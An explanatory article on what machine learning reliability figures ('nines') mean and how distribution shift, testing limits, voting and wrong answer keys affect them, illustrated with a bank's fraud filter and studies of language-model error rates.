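# Reliability figures for machine learning systems when the world changes

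## What a reliability figure says and what it leaves out

A reliability figure states how often a system does its job correctly, usually as a percentage. Engineers have long used such figures for telephone networks, servers and machine parts. Vendors now use them for machine learning systems, such as image classifiers and self-driving software, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. To get the figure, someone nearly always runs the system on cases with known answers and divides the number it gets right by the total. The result is an average over those cases. Even if the count was accurate, the figure can become false later if the cases, the correct answers or the system change.

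Suppose a bank buys a filter for fraudulent payments. The filter reads the details of each payment (amount, merchant, country, the customer's history) and passes or blocks it. The vendor calls the filter "99.9% accurate". Before the bank can use that number, it has to know what the percentage is of, whose payments it was measured on, and how long it can be expected to hold.

### Demands, error rates and nines

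A *demand* is one occasion on which the system has to do its job, such as a query, an image or a mile driven; here it is a payment. The term comes from software engineering, where one standard metric is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails when a service request arrives (Central Connecticut State University course notes, based on Sommerville's *Software Engineering*). The *error rate* is that probability for demands from a stated distribution, meaning a list of possible demands with the frequency of each. *Reliability* is one minus the error rate, for stated conditions and a stated period.

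Good systems have reliabilities just below 100%, where percentages are hard to compare, so engineers count *nines* instead. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* by Hendrycks gives the formula as k = −log10(1 − p), where p is the reliability as a decimal and k is the number of nines. A system with an error rate of 0.001 has three nines.

| Nines | Reliability | Error rate | Failures per million demands |
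|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 0.00001 | 10 |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 0.000001 | 1 |

Each additional nine in a reliability figure cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. Hendrycks points out that going from 0.99 to 0.9999 is a bigger improvement than going from 0.4 to 0.8, though it looks like almost nothing. The first change cuts errors by a factor of 100, and the second by a factor of three. He also writes that at 99.9% reliability, a mistake is "likely" by the thousandth decision. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one mistake by then is about 63%, so roughly one in three runs of a thousand decisions will pass without a mistake.

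People often miscount nines. Clawdemy's *Safety engineering for AI systems*, an online lesson on Hendrycks's chapter, lists 99% as one nine and 99.9% as two, next to a formula that gives two and three. That mistake changes the failure rate by a factor of ten, and confusing three nines with five changes it by a factor of 100. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a guide to setting targets for online services, calls 99.95% "three and a half nines", but the logarithm gives 3.3, and three and a half would be about 99.97%. Bottomley (2004), writing about clusters of servers, counts only the leading nines, which puts a cluster at 0.99987 in the same class as one at 0.999, although the second fails almost eight times as much. In a contract, it is better to write "at most one failure per 1,000 demands".

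### A property of the system and its surroundings together

Let f be the system and P the distribution of demands, where each demand consists of an input x (the payment details) and a correct answer y (fraud or no fraud). Let L(f(x), y) be 1 if the system's output counts as a failure and 0 if it does not. The error rate is then

R(f, P) = Σ P(x, y) · L(f(x), y),

where the sum runs over every combination of input and answer. In words: how often each combination occurs, times whether the system fails on it. P comes from the *data-generating process*, which is whatever in the world produces the demands and their correct answers. For the bank that means shoppers, merchants, thieves and the rules on what counts as fraud.

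f alone does not determine R. For example, at a bank where one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a vendor can truthfully sell a filter that passes every payment as 99.9% accurate. At a bank where one payment in 100 is fraudulent, the same filter is 99% accurate. It catches no fraud at either bank. A real filter catches some fraud, but its accuracy still depends on which bank's payments it processes.

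A learned system's reliability is therefore inherent only as long as P stays the same, which qualifies the statement in Hendrycks's chapter that a system "might have an inherent level of reliability" that combines with the amount of use. *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment* (Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier always chooses a class from its list, so it gets every picture of something not on the list wrong. In the paper's test sequences of 4,000 images, these unfamiliar pictures make up 1% of the first half and anywhere from 2% to 25% of the second. At 25%, the same unchanged classifier cannot exceed 75% accuracy, however good it is on familiar pictures.

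### The conditions that a bare percentage lacks

Jafarzadeh and colleagues quote the British Standards Institution's definition of reliability as the probability that an item will perform "a required function under stated conditions for a stated period of time". By this definition, a reliability figure should come with a function, a set of conditions and a period of time, and "99.9% accurate" includes none of them.

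What counts as a failure depends on the required function. The fraud filter can pass a thief's payment or block an honest customer's, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, define failure as any deviation from expected performance and add that what this means varies by domain. A careless rule for counting failures can make the figure worthless. Jafarzadeh and colleagues reject an earlier definition of reliability that adds the share of rejected images to the share of correct ones, because a classifier that rejects everything would score a perfect 1.0. Similarly, a fraud filter could avoid all errors under such a rule by sending every payment to a clerk. Some systems return a *prediction set*, a set of candidate answers that should contain the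 correct one at a stated rate, its *coverage*. For these systems a failure is a set without the correct answer, so a set of all possible answers never fails. Even a sensible rule leaves out severity. Hendrycks compares a game-playing program with an autonomous vehicle; both have three nines, but one wrong decision in a thousand has very different consequences in each.

The main stated condition is the *operational profile*, which lists the kinds of demand a system meets in use and the share of each. The conditions also include the unit of demand, because three nines (99.9%) per decision is a very different level of reliability from three nines per journey. Hendrycks notes that a vehicle is much more likely to err on a journey of 1,000 decisions than on one of 10. At three nines per decision, and with independent errors, the vehicle completes about 99% of the short journeys without a mistake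 and about 37% of the long ones.

Time can be an especially misleading unit for measuring reliability. A service that is available 99.99% of the time ("four nines") can be down for 52.56 minutes a year, according to Google's *Embracing Risk*. Google mostly measures the share of requests that succeed instead, because its services run in many places at once and some part of them is nearly always up. The choice would matter for the bank, because a 52-minute outage on the last Saturday before Christmas would affect far more payments than one in the middle of the night, even though both add the same amount of downtime.

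People omit the time period from a reliability figure more often than any other part. Lawrence (2019), in *99 Red Flags*, reports the view among his colleagues at the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, that customers should treat availability figures with extreme caution. He writes that the figure usually comes with no time period and is calculated from the likely reliability of each component, so it neither predicts how a service will perform nor records how it did. His complaint is about cloud contracts, but it applies with more force to a learned system. A *frozen model*, one whose parameters are no longer updated, does not physically wear out. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD.AI blog, nonetheless applies the classic "bathtub curve" of engineering (many early failures, then a long quiet stretch, then a rise as parts wear) to AI systems. In its version, the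 wear-out phase comes when patterns in new data move beyond those in the training data. P has then changed while the parameters have not, so a reader who pictures wear inside the machine will look for the fault in the wrong place.

Finally, a reliability figure applies to a specific item. A filter consists of a model, a threshold for blocking and anything else the bank has added, and changing any of them produces a different f. Lawrence argues that a method from hardware fits software badly mainly because software changes often, and prediction would require knowing what changes are coming, who will make them and under what conditions. Mishra and colleagues observe that developers release new versions hoping they will outperform the old ones, but the old version's figure does not cover the new one. People can also be part of the item. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from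 2017 to 2022, suspects that driverless taxis rely on remote operators more than passengers realise, though he says he does not know the details of any one company's set-up. If he is right, a figure for such a taxi service describes the car and its operators together.

With the blanks filled in, the vendor's claim might read: "Version 4.2 of the filter, at its standard threshold, wrongly passed or wrongly blocked fewer than one in 1,000 of this bank's retail card payments between January and March, judged by the fraud reports that had come in by the end of June." Somebody can check this version. It still needs a *confidence bound*, a limit computed from the test results by a statistical method that gives a correct limit in a stated share of repeated tests, such as 95%. How tight the bound is depends on how many payments the testers checked.

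### Three ways for the distribution to change

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution of the data used to calculate a figure and that of the data the system handles now. It helps to identify which part of P has changed, and the fraud filter can illustrate each case.

Suppose the bank takes over a travel-card business, and foreign hotel bookings go from 2% of its payments to 20%. A booking of any given description is as likely to be fraudulent as before. This is *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs, P(x), changes while the probability of each answer given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. The *density ratio* of an input is how many times more frequent it is now than when the figure was measured, which is ten for the hotel bookings. The overall error rate changes if the filter does better or worse on these bookings than on other payments. For a kind of payment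 that never occurred in the test, the ratio has no finite value and the old figure contains no information about the filter's performance.

Now suppose instead that thieves get hold of a database of card numbers, and fraud rises from one payment in 1,000 to one in 100. Fraudulent payments still look as they did before, and so do honest ones. This is *label shift*: P(y) changes, while P(x | y), the range of inputs typical of each answer, stays the same. The overall error rate also stays the same if the system errs equally often on every class. Jafarzadeh and colleagues assume roughly this for the familiar classes of their image classifiers, so they set aside shifts among those classes. The assumption would be poor for a fraud filter, which misses fraudulent payments and blocks honest ones at different rates.

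Label shift usually changes P(y | x) too, because payment details rarely show for certain whether a payment is fraudulent. By Bayes' rule, a payment that had a 2% chance of being fraudulent before the theft has about a 17% chance after it, although it looks exactly the same. Covariate shift and label shift still differ in what stays fixed, and a bank that mistakes one for the other will correct its figure in the wrong way.

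In *concept shift*, the correct answer for the same input changes. Suppose the bank decides to treat as fraud any transfer that a caller has tricked a customer into making. The customer typed in the right code on her own phone, and last month the correct answer for that payment was "no fraud". This month it is "fraud", so the filter's unchanged output is now an error. Mishra and colleagues illustrate the "ageing" of AI models with a program that judges the mood of social media posts and goes wrong as slang evolves. A brand-new slang word is a new input, so it is covariate shift, but an old insult that has turned into praise is concept shift. The practical difference is large because the new word is visible in the posts themselves, while the changed meaning may show up only when somebody asks what the writers meant.

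Real events tend to mix the three. The stolen card numbers will bring new kinds of payment as well as more fraud, and the effect of each on the error rate has to be calculated.

### How nines came into talk of AI

In a post to a linguistics mailing list, Zimmer (2005, *five nines*) traced the phrase "five nines" to a 1961 physics paper, which used it for the purity of gallium oxide. His earliest examples for reliability date from 1992. One concerns a network contract of the US Federal Aviation Administration. In another, the president of Stratus Computer would demonstrate a new machine by pulling out a circuit board while it kept running, and call that "five-nines engineering". Nines later became standard in contracts for servers and cloud services. By Lawrence's account, providers base the promised number more on the market than on measurement, setting it high enough to attract customers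 and low enough to keep compensation payments small. The underlying method suited dedicated, well-understood equipment such as aircraft components. A specification usually fixes the function and conditions of such a part, so a figure stated without them is less misleading.

Hendrycks introduced students of AI safety to counting nines in a chapter that borrows its tools from safety engineering. A LessWrong post, *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, compares the risks of AI with safety thresholds from other industries. It uses the logarithm of the odds, which nearly equals the number of nines when probabilities are close to one.

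In an October 2025 interview published by Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy called progress in self-driving a "march of nines", and the phrase caught on. He counted a demonstration that works 90% of the time as the first nine, and said every further nine takes the same amount of work. In his five years at Tesla, the team got through "maybe three nines or two nines". This is thin evidence, since it is one engineer's recollection and the count is uncertain, but the claim is precise enough to compare with others. Hendrycks expects each increment of improvement to become harder to obtain near 100%. That agrees with Karpathy's claim if the increments are percentage points, because if every nine takes the same work, going from 90% to 99% takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. Retellings have been less careful. Zabihi (2025), in *The March of Nines*, says each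 increase takes as much work as all the earlier ones combined. Reaching five nines would then take sixteen times as much work as reaching the first, rather than the five times that Karpathy's version implies.

Karpathy's examples suggest that part of the march has little to do with nines in the strict sense. In about 2014 he had what he called a perfect drive around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car, and thought the problem was nearly solved. He distrusts demonstrations, especially ones that someone has prepared to show him, because the product will meet situations that the demonstration did not include. The demonstration and the product have different operational profiles, so a team that goes from one to the other has to lower the error rate and also recognize that it measured its first nine on easier roads.

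The phrase soon moved from cars to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. VentureBeat applied it to business workflows, where failures compound. If each of ten steps independently succeeds 90% of the time, the whole workflow succeeds 35% of the time. In the interview itself, Patel had said that human drivers make one mistake every 400,000 miles, or about every seven years. He remarked that a coding agent with the same error rate per token of output would make a mistake in much less time, because it writes without pause.

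Karpathy's assessment of agents is an example of a reliability claim that soon went out of date. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that he found them far from reliable. Some months later, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, he said that coding agents had barely worked before December 2025 but had since become reliable, thanks to better models that stay on task for longer. He gave no error rate either time. Both statements can be true because f had changed between them.

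## Establishing the figure by testing

Before buying, the bank can test the vendor's claim on payments whose correct answers it already knows. The testers decide what counts as a failure, draw demands at random from the operational profile, count the failures, and calculate a confidence bound from the count. This is easy enough for an error rate of 1%. At 0.001%, the number of demands needed becomes the main problem, and researchers have tried to avoid it, with mixed success.

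### From a count to a bound

Testers have to set the failure rule before they see the results, because otherwise they can talk themselves into excusing a few failures. The rule also determines how much a given number of demands can show. At a bank where one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, 3,000 random payments contain about three frauds. If a fraud filter makes no errors on them, the bank learns a fair amount about its overall accuracy but almost nothing about how often it misses fraud. To show that the filter misses fewer than 1% of frauds, the bank needs about 300 fraudulent payments, so it must either test about 300,000 random payments or collect known frauds and test on those separately.

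The demands have to come from the bank's own profile. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, write that any prediction from test results requires test cases that are statistically representative of the inputs in use. They add that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. The draws must also be independent. Suppose the testers take one evening's payments instead of a random sample from the whole quarter, and that evening a thief tries the same stolen card 500 times. The filter will probably treat all 500 attempts alike, so the bank will learn little more from them than from one attempt.

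Now suppose the filter gets n independent demands right without exception. If its error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Under it, 3,000 demands without a failure support three nines, and 300,000 support five. A test with some failures can still establish the figure, but it needs more demands, as the table shows for small numbers of failures.

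| Failures in n demands | 95% upper bound | Demands needed for three nines | Demands needed for five nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 | 1,050,000 |

The testers have to choose n in advance. If they keep adding payments after each failure until the bound looks good enough, they give a bad filter several chances to pass, and the 95% no longer holds.

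Even a properly run test can pass a bad filter. At the bank with one fraud per 1,000 payments, a filter that approves every payment has about a 1 in 20 chance of handling 3,000 random payments without an error. Good filters can also fail. A filter with a true error rate of 0.05%, half of what the test allows, has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 0.01% has a 74% chance. A vendor who wants to pass three times out of four therefore needs a filter with about one more nine of reliability than the test certifies.

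### Why testing alone cannot reach the lowest rates

Aircraft control software has traditionally had to meet failure probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for flights of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to show by testing that software meets this requirement. A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails. Observing a single failure would therefore take about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

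Developers usually repair a program as they test it, and *reliability growth models* use the failures found so far to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the flight requirement allows a failure rate of only 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

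Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so demands the system handled correctly before the repair are much weaker evidence of its reliability afterwards. A bank that retrains its filter after each mistake has the same problem.

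Systems that receive few inputs in use but run quickly in tests are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing for the same flight requirement would take 1.32 years if each test takes a tenth of a second and the system gets one input a day in use. Learned systems are often like this, since a computer can classify stored images far faster than they were taken. However, someone must also check whether each output is correct, which Butler and Finelli note often takes much longer than producing it.

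The second classic argument starts from what a person should believe after a clean test. Littlewood and Strigini treat the failure rate as unknown and update an initial belief about it by Bayes' rule. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge, the chance that a program runs for a further time t, after a time t₀ without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will be clean. An even chance of a billion clean hours requires a clean test of a billion hours. By the same reasoning, 3,000 clean payments give the bank roughly an even chance of another 3,000.

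A stronger initial belief would shorten the test, but it needs its own evidence. If a development method has produced ten successes in ten projects, the same kind of calculation gives (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, for the eleventh, which is far below nine nines. Littlewood and Strigini show that for a 1,000-hour test to justify even odds of a million hours without failure, someone must have believed in nearly those odds before the test began.

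Systems this reliable may still exist. The same paper mentions American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, but this was known from the record of many switches in service. Before a system has such a record, the usual response is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let anyone assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, and plants relied on separate safety mechanisms to provide the remaining reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by such tests.

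### Steering the test towards failures

Claims about machine learning systems mostly lie between two and five nines, where testing requires a large but not absurd number of demands. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tried to reduce that number for language models. They took nine problems based on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics questions, and replaced names and numbers with slots. In one problem, a person juggles some number of balls, a fraction of them are golf balls, and a fraction of those are blue. Filling the slots in every permitted way gives roughly 100,000 versions of each problem, and a formula calculates the correct answers.

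The team tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Such models can answer the same question differently from run to run, so the team took each model's majority answer over 4 to 24 runs and counted ties as failures. To save money, they generated 16 to 40 answers per question once and drew the votes from those.

They first worked out how many demands ordinary random sampling would need. The standard error of an estimated error rate, a measure of its typical sampling error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), so for small p, n is about p divided by the square of the standard error. To measure an error rate of 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 10⁻⁶, a tester needs 10⁻⁵/10⁻¹² = 10 million demands. This is far more than the 300,000 clean demands that support five nines under the rule of three, because measuring an error rate to within about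 10% is harder than showing that it lies below a limit.

Their alternative, the *cross-entropy method*, starts with an even mix of questions and identifies which slot values appear in the failures. It makes those values more common in the next round, and after ten rounds most of the sample consists of questions that the model tends to get wrong. A raw count of failures would now be much too high, so the method weights each failure by a density ratio, which is the question's frequency in the original mix divided by its frequency in the steered sample. If a question is 30 times as common in the steered sample, a failure on it counts as one thirtieth of a failure. The team always drew a share of the sample from the original mix so that no kind of question would disappear.

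Steering reduced the number of samples needed for the same precision by a factor of up to 156. The largest reduction was for Gemini on a problem about harvesting fruit, with 16 votes per question. With four votes, the reduction for the same model and problem was only 6%. Most reductions were by more than a factor of two, but several were close to zero. The method worked best when the failures that remained after voting were concentrated on a few inputs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may not help when failures are spread widely.

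The results separate models that look much the same on an ordinary benchmark. On a problem about fish, with 16 votes, gpt-oss failed on 0.025% of questions, Gemini on 0.033% and Qwen on 0.061%. The lowest failure rate the team could estimate was 0.017%, or about 3.8 nines, fewer than the paper's title promises. For ten of the 27 pairs of model and problem, they saw no failures with eight votes. For such pairs they give an upper bound of 5.3 failures per million, based on a million draws. This is higher than the 3 per million given by the rule of three because they use a stricter 99% interval. However, those draws reused stored answers, so they are weaker evidence than a million fresh runs.

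For several pairs, a single slot value accounted for most of the failures. gpt-oss tended to get the multiplication wrong when 2/7 of the juggler's golf balls were blue, and this fraction accounted for 82% of its failures on the problem. For Gemini, a field of 35 hectares or square yards accounted for 81% of failures on the fruit problem. In a recipe that mixes teaspoons of sugar with cups of water, Qwen unnecessarily converted the cup into teaspoons when the ratio contained one cup, and this value accounted for 86% of its failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an accuracy figure cannot distinguish failures like these from random failures that occur at the same rate.

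These error rates assume Kim and colleagues' mix of questions, in which every version of a problem is equally likely. Real users do not ask about 2/7 and 9/10 equally often. There are 31 possible fractions in that slot, and the model's error rate on the juggling problem with 24 votes was 0.034%. If 2/7 caused 82% of the failures, the error rate was about 0.9% on questions with 2/7 and about 0.006% on the rest. The same model could then have two nines of reliability for a user who asks mostly about 2/7 and four nines for a user who never does.

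### Extra nines from voting

If a single system cannot reach the required level, its owner might combine several and let them vote. If three systems each failed once in a million demands, independently of one another, the majority would fail only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli show how much this depends on independence with an example in which each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is over 300 times too low. To rule out rare joint failures, the engineer would have to test for as long as if there were only one system.

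According to Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than it predicts. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to different programmers making similar mistakes and partly to some inputs being hard for everyone, so that if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

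In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) nonetheless base a reliability claim for language models on the assumption that errors are independent. They work for Lyzr, which sells AI agents. Their system splits a task into small steps, has several models carry out each step, and takes the majority answer. It starts with five votes and adds more, up to 13, if the vote is close. With a 5% error rate per vote, they report 3.4 errors per million steps, which is the target of the "Six Sigma" method of quality control in manufacturing. They call this 14,700 times better than a single model.

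The paper's appendix calculates the 3.4 from the binomial formula, not from observed errors. The formula gives the chance that most of 13 independent voters are wrong, which for those inputs is only about 1.0 per million. The calculation also assumes 13 votes every time, but the system usually stops at five. At least four of five independent voters will be wrong about 30 times per million, and under the paper's stated rule the system accepts such a vote without collecting more.

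Correlation between errors raises the error rate much more. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of models from different families. At that correlation, their formula for correlated voters gives an error rate of about 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. They conclude that the design could tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99, but solving the same formula for 13 voters gives a limit of about 0.00005. They concede that voting cannot correct errors that all the models share. To support an error rate of 3.4 per million by the rule of three, they would have to check nearly 900,000 steps without finding a mistake.

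Kim and colleagues estimated how much voting reduces errors on their mathematics problems. On the fruit problem, going from four votes to 16 cut Qwen's error rate only from 0.44% to 0.31%. If the votes had been independent and equally likely to be wrong on every question, the rate would have fallen to about four per billion. Across all the pairs that still had failures, going from the smallest number of votes to the largest cut the error rate by a factor of between 1.4 and 15, so voting added little more than one nine at best. It removed random slips but not the errors on questions that the model consistently gets wrong. The votes in this experiment all came from one model. A mixture of different models would probably do better, but a tester has to measure the error rate of the voted answers to know how much better.

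### Wrong answer keys

Counting failures requires knowing the right answers. Suppose one answer in 200 in the testers' key is wrong. A perfect system will score 99.5%. A system with five nines will also score 99.5%, and one with three nines will score 99.4%, so the test barely distinguishes them. A system that scores 100% should make the testers suspicious, because it has reproduced the key's mistakes and may have been trained on the key.

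Re-examining every disagreement is a partial remedy, and it takes little work when the system is good. In a test of 10,000 demands, a three-nines system disagrees with this key about 60 times. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Vendrow and colleagues, who corrected errors in the GSM8K answers and found that leading models still failed on about 0.1% of the questions. Without the corrections, nobody could have told those failures apart from errors in the key.

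The remedy does not catch cases in which the system and the key are wrong in the same way. The bank learns of many frauds only when a customer complains. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and customers never notice 2% of the frauds, then one payment in 50,000 is a fraud labelled "honest". The filter may pass all of these payments, and the test will count each as a success. That hidden error rate, 0.002%, is twice what five nines allows, so no number of payments labelled in this way can establish five nines.

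Kim and colleagues largely avoid errors in the answer key by computing the answers from a formula. Most useful tasks have no such formula, so people have to supply the answers. An answer key used to establish 99.999% reliability must itself contain fewer than one error in 100,000 answers, which few groups of human checkers could promise.

### The race against time

Suppose the bank's staff can check 1,000 payments a day. By the rule of three, they need three days without a failure to support three nines, 30 days for four, and 300 days for five. Allowing for one failure at five nines raises the total to about 470 days. The test mileage needed for driverless cars grows in the same way.

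The filter has to stay the same throughout those 300 days, so the vendor cannot release an update. The mix of payments and the definition of fraud must not change either. But the test will run through Christmas and the summer holidays, and thieves will try new methods. If the error rate changes, the final figure is an average over good and bad months and may not describe any of them. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant failure rate and added in a footnote that the problem is harder without this assumption, because the tester has to estimate the rate separately for each point in time.

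Sampling likely failures more heavily could shorten the wait, but only if the bank knows its current profile well enough to compute the weights. Otherwise, the highest figure the bank can establish depends on how fast its staff can check payments and how fast the payments change. If the payments stay much the same for about 90 days at a time, staff can check 90,000 of them before the profile changes. If they find no failures, the test supports an upper bound of one failure in 30,000 payments, or about four and a half nines.

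## Calculating how a change moves the figure

If the bank knows how its payments have changed since the test, it can often calculate the filter's new error rate without testing again. Sometimes it needs only the new share of each kind of payment. In other cases it has to guess, or settle for an upper limit on the error rate.

### A changed mix

Suppose gift-card purchases make up 1% of the bank's payments, and the filter gets 8.2% of them wrong. On all other payments it errs 0.018% of the time. The overall error rate is each group's share times its error rate, added up:

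0.01 × 8.2% + 0.99 × 0.018% ≈ 0.1%.

In December, gift cards rise to 10% of payments:

0.10 × 8.2% + 0.90 × 0.018% ≈ 0.84%.

The filter's reliability has fallen from three nines to two, although it treats every payment as before. The formula is the definition of the error rate with its terms sorted into groups. The change is large because 82% of the original errors fell on 1% of the payments. Kim and colleagues found that a language model's mistakes were similarly concentrated.

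The calculation assumes that the error rate within each group stays the same. Suppose the filter errs on 2% of small gift-card purchases and 30% of large ones. The 8.2% error rate for gift cards is then an average of the two, and it rises to 16% if half of the December purchases are large. The bank also has to know each group's error rate. A test on 3,000 random payments would include about 30 gift-card purchases and two or three errors on them, which is too few to tell an error rate of 8% from one of 15%.

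### A limit on how much more frequent anything becomes

A bank that does not know the error rate of each group may still know that no kind of payment has become more than B times as frequent. Let P be the old distribution, Q the new one, and w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) the density ratio of input x. If the correct answers have stayed the same, then

R(f, Q) = Σ P(x, y) · w(x) · L(f(x), y) ≤ B · R(f, P).

The error rate therefore grows at most B-fold, which lowers reliability by at most log₁₀(B) nines. For the gift cards, B is 10, so the filter could lose at most one nine. It lost 0.92, and would have lost the full nine only if all its errors had been on gift cards. The juggling problem that Kim and colleagues used has 31 equally common fractions, so a user's preference for some of them can reduce reliability by at most 1.5 nines.

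The same limit applies to label shift. The density ratio then depends on the output alone, as *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) points out, so the bank needs only one ratio for fraud and one for honest payments. Suppose the filter misses 5% of frauds and wrongly blocks 0.005% of honest payments. If fraud rises from one payment in 1,000 to one in 100, the limit says the error rate can become at most ten times as high. It becomes 5.5 times as high, rising from 0.01% to 0.055%.

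To use such a limit, the bank needs a reason to believe it will hold. Records may show how far the mix has moved in earlier years. The bank can also enforce a limit, for example by sending gift-card purchases to a clerk once they exceed 5% of the day's payments.

A clean test gives no group error rates to work with, since there were no errors, but its confidence bound scales in a similar way. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work this out for nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when something goes wrong. At the British power station Sizewell B, engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000. Nobody knows exactly how often each kind of incident will occur, so the mix in such a test may be wrong. If class i has share pᵢ in use and the system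 passed nᵢ tests on it without a failure, Bishop and Povyakalo's 95% upper bound is approximately

3 × (the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ over all classes).

When the classes appear in the same proportions in the test and in use, the bound is the rule of three. When they do not, the bound grows by a factor equal to the largest ratio of a class's share in use to its share in the test. In the paper's example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes, with only six tests on the rarest, which gives a bound of one failure in 1,000. If the rarest class then goes from 0.2% of demands to 10.2%, the bound rises 51-fold, to about 5%, though an exact calculation gives 4%. The 3,000 tests now give about the same bound as 59 tests with the right mix.

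The remedy is to test rare classes more than in proportion to their share. With 300 extra tests on the rarest class, the bound is still about 0.1% after the same change, but it can rise to about 0.23% if a different class's share grows by ten percentage points instead. With 300 extra tests on each of the five classes, the bound stays at about 0.1% as long as no class's share rises by more than ten percentage points.

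Spreading tests evenly also helps with ordinary software. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, considers a program with two equally long branches. If testers send 99% of the tests down one branch and users then use both equally, the bound on the failure rate rises about 17-fold. If testers split the tests evenly, the bound does not change even when users favor one branch. Bishop assumes that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault. Most neural networks run nearly the same code on every input, so counting lines would not help the bank, but the bank can still spread its tests over different kinds of payment.

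### Reweighting old test results

The bank does not have to sort its payments into groups. It can instead weight each result of the old test by the density ratio of that payment, which statisticians call *importance weighting*:

estimated new error rate = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Software engineers have long wanted such a calculation. Wohlin's *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* proposed a method for programs whose usage changes because of new services or new user habits.

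Suppose the old test covered 10,000 payments. The filter made eight errors on 100 gift-card purchases and two on the other 9,900 payments, for an error rate of 0.1%. To match December's mix of payments, each gift-card purchase in the test gets a weight of 10 and every other payment a weight of 0.91. The estimated error rate for December is then (8 × 10 + 2 × 0.91)/10,000, or 0.82%. This calculation doesn't require knowing which December payments were fraudulent. However, the estimate depends almost entirely on the eight gift-card errors, so the 10,000 old payments give only as much precision as a fresh test of about 1,000 December payments.

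Larger weights make this worse. If gift cards had been 0.01% of payments, the old test would have contained about one, with a weight of 1,000. If the filter got that one payment wrong, the estimate would be about ten percentage points higher. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri show simple cases in which the method fails, and prove guarantees for weights that are bounded or whose squares have a bounded average. The second condition often does not hold in practice, according to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017).

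The bank also has to find the weights. Counting how often each payment occurs won't work, because a payment has dozens of details and two payments rarely match in all of them. A common solution is to train a second classifier to tell old payments from new ones. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes this method and its weaknesses. If the classifier gives a payment an 80% probability of being new, the odds are four to one, and with equally large samples of old and new payments the density ratio is about four.

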